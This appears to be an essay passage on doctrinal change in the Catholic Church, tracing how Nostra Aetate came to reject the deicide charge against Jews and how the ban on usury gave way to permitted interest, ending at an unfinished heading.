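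In *The Church and the Jews*, Judith Hershcopf quotes two early Christian writers. Eusebius wrote that the Jews had been blind since "their deicide", and John Chrysostom told Christians to avoid them like a plague. Hershcopf wrote while the Second Vatican Council was still in progress and was not neutral, since she had prepared a study of Catholic textbooks that the American Jewish Committee (AJC), a Jewish advocacy organisation, sent to Rome. She writes that medieval popes forbade Christians to kill Jews or baptise them by force, but that the church also wanted Jews to live in degradation as witnesses to God's curse. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council required them to wear a distinctive badge.

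It is harder to say how binding the teaching was. A writer in Public Discourse argues that the church never required Catholics, as a matter of doctrine, to hold anti-Jewish attitudes. Conservative bishops at the council disagreed, saying that the new text contradicted the ordinary magisterium, meaning what popes and bishops have taught consistently without formally defining it. Preachers presented the charge as true for well over a thousand years, and it shaped church law and worship, but Catholics did not have to profess it as an article of faith. Church teaching was also not uniform. The sixteenth-century catechism issued after the Council of Trent blamed the crucifixion on all sinners, and said that Christians who sin knowingly are guiltier than the Jews, who did not know who Jesus was.

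### Jules Isaac's request

Jules Isaac, a secular Jew, brought that passage to a pope's attention. He was a French historian and former senior education official who had tried after the First World War to use history textbooks to promote peace between France and Germany. The Nazis murdered his wife and daughter. While in hiding from 1941, he began to study the Christian origins of antisemitism, and he later called this tradition the "teaching of contempt". Its three themes were that God scattered the Jews as a punishment for the crucifixion, that Judaism was degenerate in the time of Jesus, and that the Jews were guilty of deicide. Isaac argued that all three were wrong as history and as readings of scripture.

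In 1947 Isaac's suggestions formed much of the basis for the Ten Points of Seelisberg, guidelines for Christian teaching that Catholics, Protestants and Jews drew up together in Switzerland. Rabbi Abraham Skorka, in a piece from Georgetown University, writes that a Jewish representative asked Pius XII in 1945 for a document clearing the Jews of blame for Jesus's death, and that Isaac made a similar request in 1949. Pius did not issue one, but in 1949 he allowed translators to soften "perfidious" to "unbelieving" in the Good Friday prayer for the Jews.

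John XXIII was a better prospect. He had removed the word from the prayer altogether in 1959, a year before he met Isaac. In notes published after his death, Isaac (1968) describes making enquiries in Paris and Aix during December and assembling a dossier for the meeting. It included the passages from the catechism of Trent, as proof that the deicide charge contradicted the church's own doctrine. Isaac introduced himself to the pope as a non-Christian, but he argued that the church should be truer to its own sources. David Beetham's definition of legitimacy requires this kind of justification from the believers' own premises.

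Isaac and Pope John XXIII met on 13 June 1960 for about half an hour. Isaac told the pope that Catholic opinion was divided between contempt and a newer "purifying" movement, and that only the head of the church could point out the right direction. He suggested a small committee to study the question, and John answered that he had been thinking of that since the conversation began. When Isaac asked if he could take away some hope, the pope said Isaac had a right to more than hope, but that he would have to consult his officials because "it isn't an absolute monarchy here."

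On 18 September, John gave the matter to Cardinal Augustin Bea, a German Jesuit and biblical scholar who headed the new Secretariat for Promoting Christian Unity. Accounts differ on what John asked for. Bea told the council in 1963 that he had prepared a text at the late pope's "express command", and the Vatican's *A Journey of Hope* (2026), a note for the declaration's sixtieth anniversary, repeats that John entrusted him with drafting it. Stransky, who was on Bea's staff, calls this a myth and says John asked only for the Secretariat to help the church reflect on the Jewish question before the council. Stransky is probably right about 1960, since Bea had an obvious interest in citing a dead and much-loved pope to doubtful bishops. The difference matters less after the council's first session, when John confirmed the mandate in a handwritten note.

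Others were already asking for change before Isaac's audience. The Council of Centers on Jewish-Christian Relations (CCJR), which collects the documents behind the declaration, lists a 24 April 1960 statement rejecting antisemitism by the faculty of the Pontifical Biblical Institute in Rome, and 8 June recommendations from a Catholic institute at Seton Hall University in New Jersey.

### Six versions of the text

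The drafters changed their minds several times about the three most sensitive points. This table shows the main versions, including the one the bishops adopted.

| Version | The word "deicide" | Blame for the crucifixion | The future of the Jews |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1961 | Does not appear, though the drafters call it unjust to describe the Jews as accursed | No statement | The church longs for union with the Jewish people |
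| November 1963 | It is wrong to call the Jews a deicidal people | Not the whole people then alive, and even less the people of today | No statement of hope for union |
| March 1964 | Catholics must never present the Jews as guilty of deicide | Christ died because of everyone's sins | No statement of hope for union |
| September 1964 | Does not appear | Catholics must not blame the Jews "of our time" | The church expects the Jewish people to enter it |
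| November 1964 | Catholics must never present the Jews as guilty of deicide | Not the whole people then alive, much less the people of today | All peoples will one day call on God with a single voice |
| October 1965 | Does not appear | Jewish authorities and their followers pressed for Christ's death, but neither all Jews then alive nor Jews today are to blame | As in November 1964 |

Members of Bea's Secretariat wrote the 1961 version, which is available in English in *On The Jews* (2009), a blogger's copy of a Boston College collection. They expressed their hope for union with the Jews in terms quite close to those that caused an outcry in 1964. The text was friendly, but it did not mention the deicide charge, which Jewish organisations most wanted the Church to reject.

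In June 1962 the World Jewish Congress announced that an Israeli official would attend the council as an observer. Arab states protested, and the council's organisers took the text on the Jews off the agenda before it reached the bishops. Hershcopf thought that conservatives might have blocked it anyway. In the new version of November 1963, Bea's staff rejected the deicide charge by name and made the text a chapter of a longer document on Christian unity. The council's moderators called a vote on the first three chapters and promised one on the other two, including the chapter on the Jews, "in a few days", but the session ended before that vote was held.

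The text was weakened during 1964 by changes that, Stransky writes, soon turned out to have come from the Vatican's Secretariat of State. Archbishop John Heenan of Westminster, vice-president of Bea's Secretariat, blamed "inexperienced experts" from elsewhere. The new wording, which the New York Herald Tribune published on 3 September, protected only modern Jews from blame and left open whether Jews in Jesus's time were guilty. It also stated the church's expectation that the Jews would join it, then said that Catholics should "therefore" treat them well. Many Jewish readers took this to mean that Catholics should respect Jews because they might convert.

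Bea introduced this version on 25 September, in a speech translated by CCJR. He told the bishops that the members of his Secretariat had not been able to examine the section on deicide, and that he would welcome suggestions. Over the next two sitting days, most of the speakers asked for the earlier text back or for an explicit rejection of the deicide charge. The Secretariat restored it, and on 20 November the bishops approved the part about the Jews by 1,770 to 185.

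### Heschel and the hope of conversion

Abraham Joshua Heschel, a professor at the Jewish Theological Seminary in New York, pressed hardest on the question of conversion. He met Bea in Rome in December 1961 and sent him a memorandum the following May, written with the AJC's help. He asked the council to reject the deicide charge, accept Jews as Jews and not as potential converts, support scholarly and civic cooperation, and create church agencies to combat prejudice. When he saw the weakened text in September 1964, he answered that he was ready to go to Auschwitz at any time if the alternative was conversion. He took his objections to Paul VI in person that month.

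Other Jews thought it was a mistake to take part. Rabbi Joseph Soloveitchik, a leading Orthodox thinker, believed that Jews should ask the church for a statement against antisemitism but should not argue with it about its prayers and theology. According to Stransky, one reason for this caution was that if the Catholic Church changed its beliefs partly at the request of Jews, it might ask Jews to change theirs in return.

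Heschel got much of what he wanted, but Catholic bishops made the case in the council. Cardinal Joseph Ritter of St Louis asked for less offensive wording, and Archbishop Patrick O'Boyle of Washington said that the passage reminded many Jews of forced conversions. According to the council's record, which CCJR quotes, many bishops wanted to avoid any appearance of proselytism, and others wanted the Christian hope to include all peoples. The revised sentence refers to a day "known to God alone" and doesn't say that any particular group will convert. It doesn't renounce missions to Jews, and a bishop who hoped for their conversion could vote for it with a clear conscience.

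The AJC also approached bishops directly, as its confidential record of the campaign describes (American Jewish Committee, 1964). In April 1964 Cardinal Francis Spellman of New York told the AJC's annual meeting that it was absurd to believe any group carried a continuing guilt as a curse. A month later, when an AJC delegation asked Paul VI about deicide, the pope declined to discuss it but said he shared the feelings Spellman had expressed. So Spellman's speech at the AJC's meeting gave the pope something he could endorse without negotiating doctrine with visitors.

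### The opposition

The bishops who opposed the text had different reasons. The heads of the Eastern Catholic churches in the Middle East were afraid for their people. On 28 September 1964, Cardinal Ignatius Tappouni, the Syrian patriarch, spoke for himself and four other patriarchs and asked the council to drop the declaration. According to the transcript in CCJR's *The Council's Deliberations (1)*, he said that they had no quarrel with the Jewish religion and that almost all of them were Semites themselves, but that a declaration would seriously harm their pastoral work. An Egyptian bishop said privately that if they did not oppose it, they would not be able to go home.

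Their fear was reasonable, because Arab governments saw any kindness to the Jews as support for Israel. Two days after Tappouni's speech, the Syrian premier urged the leaders of Catholic communities in his country to press the pope to stop the text. Bea had already assured John XXIII that the text would not imply Vatican recognition of Israel, and he told the bishops that the renewal it would bring to the church was worth the risk that some people would exploit it politically.

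Other opponents, mostly from Latin America, Italy and Spain according to Stransky, objected on theological grounds. They challenged the drafters to prove their claims from tradition, beginning with scripture. The conservative heads of the council's Theological Commission had refused in 1961 even to receive the Secretariat's papers on the Jews. During the first two sessions someone sent the bishops antisemitic books, one of them 900 pages long, claiming that a Jewish fifth column among the clergy was plotting against the church.

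Not every conservative defended the deicide charge, but a bishop could reject it and still keep much of the old hostility toward Jews. Cardinal Ernesto Ruffini of Palermo agreed that no one could call the Jews deicides, and called the word silly because nobody can kill God. He then said that the Jews should be urged to love Christians in return, and accused them of promoting Freemasonry.

Some bishops from Asia and Africa asked why the council should address Jews and not the much larger number of people who followed other religions. The drafters added Hindus, Buddhists and Muslims in response, turning a statement on the Jews into a declaration on all religions. Stransky believes this saved the statement, because the broader text was harder to read as a gesture to Israel.

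### Why the word "deicide" disappeared

In 1965 the drafters took the word "deicide" out again. According to *Jesuit Organ in U.S. Pleads for Restoration of Dropped Words*, a Jewish Telegraphic Agency report, the Secretariat's reasons were that the word was odious in any context and that it could lead to false theological interpretations. Christians believe that Jesus was God, so in one sense whoever killed him killed God. If the council had declared that there had been no deicide, some Catholics might have taken it to mean that Jesus was not divine. The Secretariat said that expressions like "Christ-killers" should still disappear from Christian speech. The Jesuit editors whose article the agency reported asked why the council could not say that itself.

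The historian John Connelly, quoted in Fresh Writing's *The Second Vatican Council and the Catholic Jewish Conversation*, gives a less flattering explanation, that they removed the word "in an attempt to mollify opponents". The timing supports him. The theological problem already existed in 1963 and 1964, when the Secretariat used the word in three drafts. Its main new problem in 1965 was getting the text through a final vote. JTA's *Ecumenical Council Declaration on Jews Undergoing Drastic Revisions* reports that a group headed by Bishop Luigi Carli of Segni had proposed a shorter version that would mention only "forgiveness" for the Jews. Removing one word may have seemed a minor concession by comparison.

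If dropping the word "deicide" was a concession, it won few votes at first. On 15 October 1965 the bishops approved the revised section on the Jews by 1,763 to 250, according to JTA's *Text of the Ecumenical Council Declaration Relating to Jews*. The version with the word had drawn only 185 no votes the year before. Some of the new opponents may have wanted a stronger text. Stransky estimates that two-thirds of those who had voted no on particular points then voted yes on the whole declaration, because they preferred a text with some defects to none. It passed on 28 October by 2,221 to 88.

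The drafters made other changes that Jewish groups disliked. They weakened "condemns" to "deplores" in the passage on hatred of the Jews, and added that Jewish authorities had pressed for Christ's death. Bishop Léon Elchinger of Strasbourg had suggested in 1964 that the council ask forgiveness for the wrongs Christians had done to Jews, but the final text does not. Whether a change to a doctrine is rightful depends partly on whether the people the doctrine wronged are owed a request for forgiveness.

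Carli did not accept that the deicide question was settled. Eight days after the vote, Bea answered Carli's claim that it was legitimate to speak of a "sin of deicide", according to The Evangelization Station's *Augustin Cardinal Bea Defends Jews Against Deicide*.

### The argument from Romans

The bishops took their main argument from chapters 9 to 11 of Paul's letter to the Romans, where Paul, himself a Jew, asks why most Jews have not accepted Jesus and whether God has therefore rejected them. The declaration draws on three parts of his answer. Paul writes that "theirs" are the covenants, the law and the promises (9:4–5), and the bishops kept his present tense. He compares Israel to an olive tree onto which God has grafted non-Jewish Christians as wild shoots (11:17–24), so the church still draws its life from Jewish roots. He also says that the Jews remain dear to God because of their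 ancestors, since God does not take back his gifts or his call (11:28–29). Catholics therefore may not describe the Jews as rejected or cursed, as if scripture taught this.

Cardinal Achille Liénart of Lille made the same argument in the 1964 debate and cited other New Testament passages against the deicide charge. In Acts, Peter tells the people of Jerusalem that they and their rulers acted in ignorance. Paul tells the Corinthians that the rulers of this world would not have crucified Jesus if they had understood who he was. Liénart concluded that people who did not know Jesus was God could not be guilty of killing God. Bea added that about four and a half million Jews lived elsewhere in the Roman Empire at the time and could hardly be to blame for what a court in Jerusalem did.

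This reading of Romans is strong but selective. The first half of 11:28 calls the Jews "enemies" as regards the gospel, and the bishops quoted only the second half. Other passages are harsher, including the verse in 1 Thessalonians where Paul says that the Jews killed Jesus and the prophets. Bea read that verse to the council, set it beside Paul's grief for the Jews in Romans, and argued that Christians should imitate Paul's charity. A conservative could fairly reply that the bishops were choosing among texts the church had had for nineteen centuries, and that it had usually given more weight to the harsher ones.

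The bishops could not answer that reply by citing earlier popes. The notes to section 4 of the Second Vatican Council's *Nostra Aetate (4. Abschnitt, Latein)* (1965) cite only the Bible, apart from one reference to *Lumen Gentium*, a document on the church that the same council had approved in November 1964. They cite no church father, pope or earlier council on the Jews, though the notes to the section on Muslims cite Gregory VII, an eleventh-century pope. Section 4 appeals to continuous teaching only once, when it says the church has always believed that Christ died freely for the sins of all.

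Reformers could have drawn on earlier Church texts, but most were awkward. Medieval popes had protected Jews from violence while accepting their subjection. In 1928 the Vatican's Holy Office condemned antisemitism, but First Things' *The Holocaust* (2003) quotes its definition as hatred of "the people once called by God". The word "once" implies that God no longer calls the Jews, which Romans 11 denies. The same decree also dissolved a Catholic group that had wanted to reform the Good Friday prayer. The best text was the catechism of Trent, which Jules Isaac had given to John XXIII, and the Church used it a generation later. The USCCB's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* clears the Jews of collective guilt, then states that all sinners were responsible for Christ's Passion and quotes Trent in support.

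### Who did the decisive work?

In his 2012 book *From Enemy to Brother*, Connelly argues that converts from Judaism and Protestantism made the change possible. They were mostly German-speaking and had begun to fight racism in the church in the 1930s. The best known is John Oesterreicher, a priest of Jewish birth who fled Austria, founded the Seton Hall institute and helped to draft the declaration. Leo Rudloff, a Benedictine abbot who worked on it with him, later deferred to him as its principal author. Karl Thieme, a convert from Protestantism, had published proposals on the subject in the 1950s. Connelly calls such people "border transgressors" because they kept a complicated loyalty to more than one community.

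Crane and Moore (2013), in *Cracks in the Theology of Contempt*, accept much of this but think it leaves out the French. Jacques Maritain, a philosopher who converted from Protestantism, and his wife Raïssa, who converted from Judaism, were writing against antisemitism before the war. Change was slow even for Jacques, who still wrote in 1937 that the Jews suffered because they had chosen the world. In 1943 he advised Oesterreicher to use renewed language about Israel that would not cause injury. Crane and Moore also include Henri de Lubac, a Jesuit from an old Catholic family. He led the return to early Christian sources, which gave the council much of its method, and he denounced antisemitism in clandestine publications during the German occupation of France.

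Isaac is the worst fit for the thesis that converts were decisive. He never converted, and the Vatican itself treats his request as the beginning of the declaration. Bea, who steered the text through the council, was a lifelong Catholic. Converts probably did most of the theological work, and Connelly gives the best explanation of why Romans 11 was available to draw on in 1960, but "decisive" overstates their role. They also had less standing than other insiders. Opponents who circulated tales of a Jewish fifth column were targeting priests like Oesterreicher, whose Jewish birth they treated as proof of disloyalty.

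To explain why the bishops voted as they did, the sociologist Melissa Wilde argues in *Vatican II: A Sociological Analysis of Religious Change* (2007) that the reformers won partly because they were better organised. They believed bishops should make decisions together and built a network of national conferences early, while conservatives who looked to Rome for authority were slower to organise. She also relates bishops' views to the church's position in their own countries. Bishops who lived alongside strong Protestant churches had more reason to care what other Christians thought of them than bishops in Italy and Spain, where the Catholic Church had almost no rivals.

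Wilde's main cases are religious freedom, the Virgin Mary and birth control, but her account also fits the debate on the Jews fairly well. In September 1964, 170 of the 240 American bishops met in Rome and agreed to press for a stronger text, and bishops from Germany, Austria, the Netherlands and England also spoke for it. Theological opposition came largely from countries where Catholics had little competition, though Cardinal Giacomo Lercaro of Bologna and Bishop Sergio Méndez Arceo of Cuernavaca in Mexico both wanted a stronger declaration. The Eastern patriarchs lived among other religions and still opposed the declaration, but the neighbours whose opinion they had to consider were Muslims, so their votes support the general idea that bishops look to the people around them. Although the declaration's supporters were better organised, the minority's control of procedure delayed a vote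 by at least a year.

Lercaro told the bishops that the document had come from the church's deeper knowledge of its own mystery, and especially of its worship, which begins with Jewish scripture and a Jewish meal. He said that neither the war nor human feeling, however proper, had brought the church to it. In 2026, by contrast, the Vatican described *Nostra Aetate* under the heading "a Response to the Shoah", the Hebrew name for the Holocaust. The later account fits the evidence better, since Bea had told the council in 1963 that Nazi persecution made the declaration necessary. Lercaro may have been describing what he thought ought to move the church, at a time when admitting outside pressure would have given the conservatives an argument.

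### Reception since 1965

The council's text did not explicitly say that God's covenant with the Jews is still in force, or that the church should give up missions to them, though Catholics now often attribute both positions to it. The Vatican's Commission for Religious Relations with the Jews later addressed some of what the council left out in guidelines in 1974, notes for preachers and teachers in 1985, and *The Gifts and the Calling of God Are Irrevocable* in December 2015 (all listed by CCJR). In 2015 the commission rejected the view that the church has simply replaced Israel. It said that the Catholic Church neither runs nor supports any institutional mission aimed at Jews, though individual Catholics should still bear witness to their faith. It also said that Jews share in God's salvation, and called it a mystery how they do so without confessing Christ. The commission described the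 2015 text as a reflection and not as magisterial teaching, so a Catholic who disagrees with it isn't rejecting a ruling of the church.

Some traditionalists reject the declaration itself. Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre, who had been Carli's ally at the council, founded the Society of Saint Pius X in 1970, and its members still reject much of what the council decided. In 2009 Benedict XVI lifted the excommunication of four of the society's bishops, hoping to bring them back. This provoked a crisis with Jewish leaders because one of the four, Richard Williamson, had denied that the Nazis used gas chambers. CCJR's website now describes the society as in schism. Catholics loyal to Rome also still disagree about the liturgy. *The Liturgical Reform and the Jews* (Homiletic & Pastoral Review, 2025), by a Catholic writer, returns to the AJC's 1961 complaints about anti-Jewish passages in Catholic worship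 on the grounds that the question is still open.

It is harder to establish what ordinary Catholics believe. In 2004, soon after the release of Mel Gibson's film *The Passion of the Christ*, the Pew Research Center found that 26% of Americans thought the Jews were responsible for Christ's death, up from 19% in a 1997 poll. Those figures cover all Americans, not just Catholics. The question is also a poor test of *Nostra Aetate*, because someone who thinks only that the authorities in Jerusalem pressed for the execution, as the bishops wrote, could reasonably answer yes. *In Our Time*, from the American Jewish newspaper The Forward, called the declaration's impact little short of miraculous but described the deicide charge as still commonplace in Latin America. That is only an impression, but the change may plausibly have spread more slowly in regions where few Catholics have Jewish neighbours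 and many learn the Passion story from popular plays and processions.

*A Journey of Hope*, issued by three Vatican departments, including the one responsible for doctrine, on 16 September 2026, calls section 4 of the 1965 declaration the first magisterial statement that clearly recognises the Jewish roots of Christianity. This is consistent with the absence of earlier papal teaching in the section's notes. The document also lists "Persistent Resistance and Misunderstandings" among the challenges the declaration still faces. On whether the church reversed itself in 1965, it refers to a "profound change" in how the church understands its relations with other religions, then describes what later popes did as "a Continuity". Benedict XVI had defended a similar view of the council as reform within continuity. But the document applies "Continuity" only to the popes after the declaration, and the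 harder comparison is with the popes before it.

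## How did the Catholic Church come to permit interest on loans?

The Catholic Church came to permit interest gradually, by widening the exceptions to its ban on usury. Medieval theologians defined usury as any charge made for a loan as such, whatever the rate. Over the following centuries, theologians and popes accepted one reason after another why a lender might receive more than he lent, until almost any ordinary loan qualified. The church's law still contained the medieval rule in 1917, next to a permission to charge the rate that the state allowed. No pope or council announced that Catholics could lend at interest, whereas a council voted on the church's teaching about the Jews in 1965, and a letter ended the Latter-day Saint restriction in 1978.

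### Why it was unjust to charge for a loan

The ban applied to one kind of contract, which Roman lawyers called a *mutuum*. The lender hands over things that people weigh, measure or count, such as wine, corn or money. The Distributist Review's *Is Usury Still a Sin?* explains that the borrower gives back an equal amount of the same kind, but not the same items. Someone who borrows a sack of wheat, for example, eats the wheat and returns a different sack.

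Thomas Aquinas, the Dominican friar whose work became the standard for later Catholic theologians, made his argument against interest around 1270. In *The Summa Theologica* (English edition of 1947), he reasons that people use wine by drinking it, so nobody can sell its use separately from the wine itself. A lender who wants his wine back and a fee for its use is selling the same thing twice, or selling something that does not exist. A tenant can use a house without consuming it, so the owner can fairly charge rent and still get the house back. Aquinas treated money like wine because people use it by spending it. A lender who asks for his 1,000 florins back has asked for the full price of what he gave, and anything more is a charge for nothing.

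This argument applies at any rate of interest and to rich and poor borrowers alike. A loan to a rich merchant at 1% is as usurious as a loan to a widow at 40%, though it does less harm. Aquinas also considered the objection that the borrower agrees to pay. He answered that the borrower agrees only under a kind of necessity, because he needs the money and the owner will not lend it otherwise.

To a modern reader, the argument's weak point is that it treats 1,000 florins now and 1,000 florins next year as the same thing, when most people would rather have the money now. Aquinas's rulings on sales show how awkward this is. A seller commits usury if he charges more than the just price because the customer will pay later, but not if he accepts less than the just price to get his money sooner. The difference between the early and late prices could be identical in both cases, so the verdict depends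 on whether the seller is demanding extra or giving something up.

Scripture supplied the authority. In Luke's gospel, Jesus tells his followers to lend and hope for nothing from it. The book of Deuteronomy is less convenient, since it forbids Israelites to charge each other but lets them charge foreigners. Aquinas thought that God had only tolerated this, to prevent something worse. (Jewish jurists read the passage differently.)

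### The penalties

Church councils enforced the ban with increasing severity. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council's *Canons* declared usurers infamous for life and denied them a Christian burial unless they repented. In 1179 the Third Lateran Council complained that many people were giving up other business to practise usury as if it were lawful. It barred "notorious" usurers from communion and suspended any priest who buried one until he had satisfied his bishop. Limiting these penalties to "notorious" usurers probably made them easier to apply to a pawnbroker, whose trade everyone knew about, than to a banker who hid his charge in the price of something else.

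The Council of Vienne, in 1311 and 1312, acted against town governments whose statutes allowed usury and made debtors pay it. It decreed excommunication for officials who made such laws in future, and gave those with existing laws three months to delete them. It also ordered church authorities to make moneylenders open their accounts, and to punish as a heretic anyone who stubbornly maintained that usury was not a sin. After that, the ban is hard to describe as a mere policy, because a Catholic who denied the teaching behind it risked a trial for heresy.

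A repentant usurer also had to return the interest he had taken. Aquinas added that he could keep any profit he had made by trading with the money, because that profit came mainly from his own work. Later theologians used the same reasoning in favor of lenders.

### Reasons from outside the loan

Aquinas accepted that lending could cost the lender something, and that the borrower could agree to make it good. A reason of this kind is an extrinsic title, meaning that it lies outside the loan itself. The word "interest" comes from the Latin term that lawyers used for such compensation, the difference between the lender's position after the loan and what it would otherwise have been. These titles came up most often:

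- Loss suffered (*damnum emergens*). A man lends the money he had set aside for his roof, and the rain ruins his grain. He may agree with the borrower in advance on compensation. Aquinas allowed this, because the lender is avoiding a loss and not selling the use of money.
- Gain forgone (*lucrum cessans*). A merchant lends money that he would have put into a cargo of wool. Aquinas refused this title, since the lender would be selling a profit that he does not yet have and might never get. His contemporary Hostiensis, a canon lawyer, was willing to allow it to a merchant who lent out of charity, and later theologians gradually widened the permission.
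- Late payment (*poena conventionalis*). The two sides agree on a penalty if the borrower misses the due date. It was legitimate only if the lender really wanted the money on time. A dishonest lender could lend for a month to someone who obviously needed a year, and collect the penalty for the other eleven.

The exception for forgone gain, which let lenders charge for the profit they could have made by investing the money instead, did the most to shrink the ban on interest. Hardly any lender could honestly claim it in a village with nothing to invest in, but a great many could in sixteenth-century Antwerp, where people with savings could put them into trade. More lenders could therefore qualify as the economy grew, without anyone having to restate the principle. Catholics who deny that the church ever reversed itself rely heavily on this point.

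Risk was more disputed. A thirteenth-century papal letter dealt with someone who lends to a trader going to sea or to market and takes on the risk himself. The surviving Latin text calls this lender a usurer. Readers who thought the pope could not have meant that supposed that a copyist had dropped the word "not". *Denzinger EN 824*, from the standard collection of church teaching, includes the word in brackets.

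The Jesuit Leonard Lessius (1554–1623) extended the titles, or accepted grounds for charging interest, as far as anyone. He lived in the Low Countries and knew the businessmen of Antwerp well. According to *Moral Economy and the Jesuits* (Vismara, 2018), he compared money in a merchant's hands to seed corn, because human work can make both of them yield. A merchant who lends his money therefore gives up the profit it could yield, and can charge for that. Aquinas had credited a trader's profit to his industry, and Lessius used that industry to justify the lender's charge. He also accepted charges for the trouble of managing a loan, the hope of gain and the fear of loss. Vismara writes that interest thus became legitimate in almost every case. His critics protested that if lenders applied all these titles literally, nothing would remain of the ban. They were surely right about the practical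 effect, although Lessius himself warned that what is lawful in theory isn't always lawful in a particular case.

### Annuities and pawn banks

Lenders could also avoid the ban by using a contract that was not a loan. In an annuity contract (*census*), the buyer paid a lump sum and the seller owed him a fixed payment every year, originally out of the produce of a piece of land. A buyer who paid 1,000 florins for 50 florins a year earned 5%, as he would have on a loan at that rate. But he had bought an income, as he might have bought an orchard, and usually could not demand his 1,000 florins back, though the seller could generally end the payments by returning the price. Pope Martin V approved such contracts in Silesia in 1425. Sellers later secured annuities on their general income or their own labour, which made the contracts look more like loans, and in 1569 Pius V tried to restrict annuities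 to productive land.

Franciscan preachers promoted pawn banks called *montes pietatis* in Italian cities from the 1460s to give the poor an alternative to moneylenders, many of whom were Jews. The banks made small loans and held the borrowers' goods as security. To cover their costs, they charged borrowers slightly more than the sum lent.

On 4 May 1515 Pope Leo X settled a long argument about the *montes pietatis*, credit organisations that lent to the poor, in the Fifth Lateran Council's *On the reform of credit organisations*. Critics said that charging so much per pound on top of the sum lent was usury, and that it was unfair to take the running costs from the poor borrowers alone. Defenders answered that the charge was not for the loan itself, that whoever benefits from a service should bear its cost, and that five earlier popes had approved the *montes*. Leo ruled for the defenders,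 on condition that the charge covered only expenses and left no profit, though he thought it would be holier still if donors paid the costs and the loans were free. Anyone who preached that the permitted charge was usury faced immediate excommunication. Two centuries earlier, the bishops at Vienne had threatened people who said that usury was no sin.

Catholic writers often quote a definition from the same document, in which usury is gain from something unproductive "without any work, any expense or any risk". The definition is part of Leo's summary of the critics' argument, so it is doubtful that the council meant to adopt it. The definition seems to leave a great deal of room for lenders who do work, pay expenses or take risks, but the ruling itself only lets a charitable lender recover its costs, which is of little help to a banker who lends to make a living.

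### The triple contract

Partnerships had always been lawful, and Aquinas had explained why. A lender transfers ownership of the money to the borrower, who must repay it all whatever happens. But an investor in a merchant's business still owns the money and bears the risk of the trade, so he can claim a share of the profit.

The triple contract added two agreements to a partnership. Suppose an investor puts 1,000 florins into a merchant's business and expects to make 10%. He gives up 3 percentage points of that return to have the merchant insure his capital, and another 2 to receive a fixed payment instead of an uncertain one.

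| Agreement | What the investor gives up | What he is left with on 1,000 florins |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership | Nothing | An expected 100 florins, with his capital at risk |
| Insurance of the capital | 30 florins (3%) | An expected 70 florins, with his capital safe |
| Sale of the uncertain profit for a fixed sum | 20 florins (2%) | 50 florins (5%), whatever happens |

At the end of the year the merchant owes 1,050 florins, whether his ships come in or sink. A loan of 1,000 florins at 5% would produce the same payments on the same dates.

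Defenders pointed out that the investor could have bought the insurance from a stranger and sold his uncertain profit to a third person. If each agreement was lawful alone, it was hard to say why making all three with the same merchant should be a sin. One reply is that Aquinas had justified the investor's profit by his risk, so an investor who has paid the merchant to take the risk is effectively a lender. On Aquinas's premises this reply seems the better argument, but the defenders had still found a difficulty for the old doctrine, because an investor who insures himself with a stranger also ends up with a safe return on his capital.

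Johann Eck, later one of Martin Luther's main Catholic opponents, defended the 5% contract, also called the triple contract, in a public debate at Bologna in 1515. The Fuggers, an Augsburg banking family, supported him. Jesuits in Germany disagreed about the contract, and some refused to absolve people who lent at 5%. Peter Canisius, who wrote a widely used catechism, thought it was probably acceptable but asked his superiors. Vismara reports that a committee of Jesuit theologians failed to settle the question in 1573. A second committee concluded in 1581 that a plain loan at 5% was not legitimate in itself but that the triple contract was. Since the payments are the same, the members must have thought the moral difference lay in what the two sides were agreeing to.

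In 1586 Pope Sixtus V issued a bull against partnerships that guaranteed the investor's capital and a fixed return. The bull seemed to rule out the triple contract, but theologians disagreed about what it meant, and Lessius still defended the contract in the next century. He thought a single agreement could replace the three, and he accepted returns of 8 to 10%.

Lessius's reasons were partly practical. The contract gave merchants cheap funds and gave widows and orphans a steady income. If the church forbade it, he wrote, people with savings but no land would turn to hidden usury and fraud, or would spend their capital until they could no longer marry off their daughters or pay for their sons' studies. This argument weighs costs against benefits, which Tetlock's experiments suggest believers resent when a sacred value is involved. But Lessius wrote in Latin for confessors and other theologians.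 Vismara notes that Jesuits who took a broad view in their theological works were often quite severe in their sermons and catechisms.

### The reaction, and Benedict XIV

The ban on interest tightened again from the middle of the seventeenth century, as stricter moralists gained influence in the church and accused the Jesuits of excusing almost anything. In 1679 Innocent XI condemned the proposition that a lender may ask for more than he lent simply because everyone values present money more than future money. This argument, the time value of money, was the most direct answer to Aquinas. The Jesuit Juan de Cárdenas then cut the accepted grounds for charging interest back to loss suffered, gain forgone and the risk of losing the capital. Another Jesuit, Paul Gabriel Antoine, argued that a thousand coins left in a chest are worth no more today than in two years' time.

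These disputes affected people's livelihoods, because a priest could refuse absolution to a lender. When Lyon seemed likely to lose its Jesuits in the 1760s, some residents feared that the stricter Oratorian priests would replace them. One resident wrote that a single word from an Oratorian could take a hundred thousand crowns out of trade and ruin more than fifty families.

The Church's most authoritative statement on interest came on 1 November 1745. The city of Verona had borrowed at 4%, and local clergy disagreed about whether its lenders were usurers. Scipione Maffei, a scholar and friend of Pope Benedict XIV, wrote a treatise defending interest. His view was close to that of the Protestant reformer John Calvin, who had allowed interest on loans to the rich, according to the old Catholic Encyclopedia article on usury at New Advent. The pope appointed a committee of about a dozen, including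 two Jesuits, Egidio Giuli and Domenico Turano, who agreed on the definition of usury but took opposite positions on actual contracts.

In *Vix Pervenit*, Benedict XIV wrote to the bishops of Italy to correct opinions spread by the dispute over the Verona loan, though he did not rule on that loan itself. He repeated that it is a sin to ask for more than the amount lent simply because of the loan, even if the charge is small, the borrower is rich or he will use the money profitably. But he also said that a lender can have a just reason to ask for more on grounds separate from the loan, called titles, and that people can invest their money through other kinds of contract. He warned them not to assume that such a title is always present.

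Giuli and Turano could both accept this because a strict priest could stress the definition and a lenient one the exceptions, much as bishops with different hopes for the Jews could later vote for the same sentence in *Nostra Aetate*. Benedict did settle that the argument would be about exceptions. After 1745 a Catholic theologian could hardly say that Aquinas had been wrong about loans, but he could say that nearly every modern loan involved some separate circumstance that justified interest.

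Some theologians, especially at Ingolstadt in Bavaria, taught that a ruler could authorise interest for the public good, and that this permission was itself an extrinsic title. Under this "title of civil law", a lender did not need to show that he had lost anything. Daniele Concina, a strict Dominican, called such theology monstrous and unheard of.

### "Not to be disturbed"

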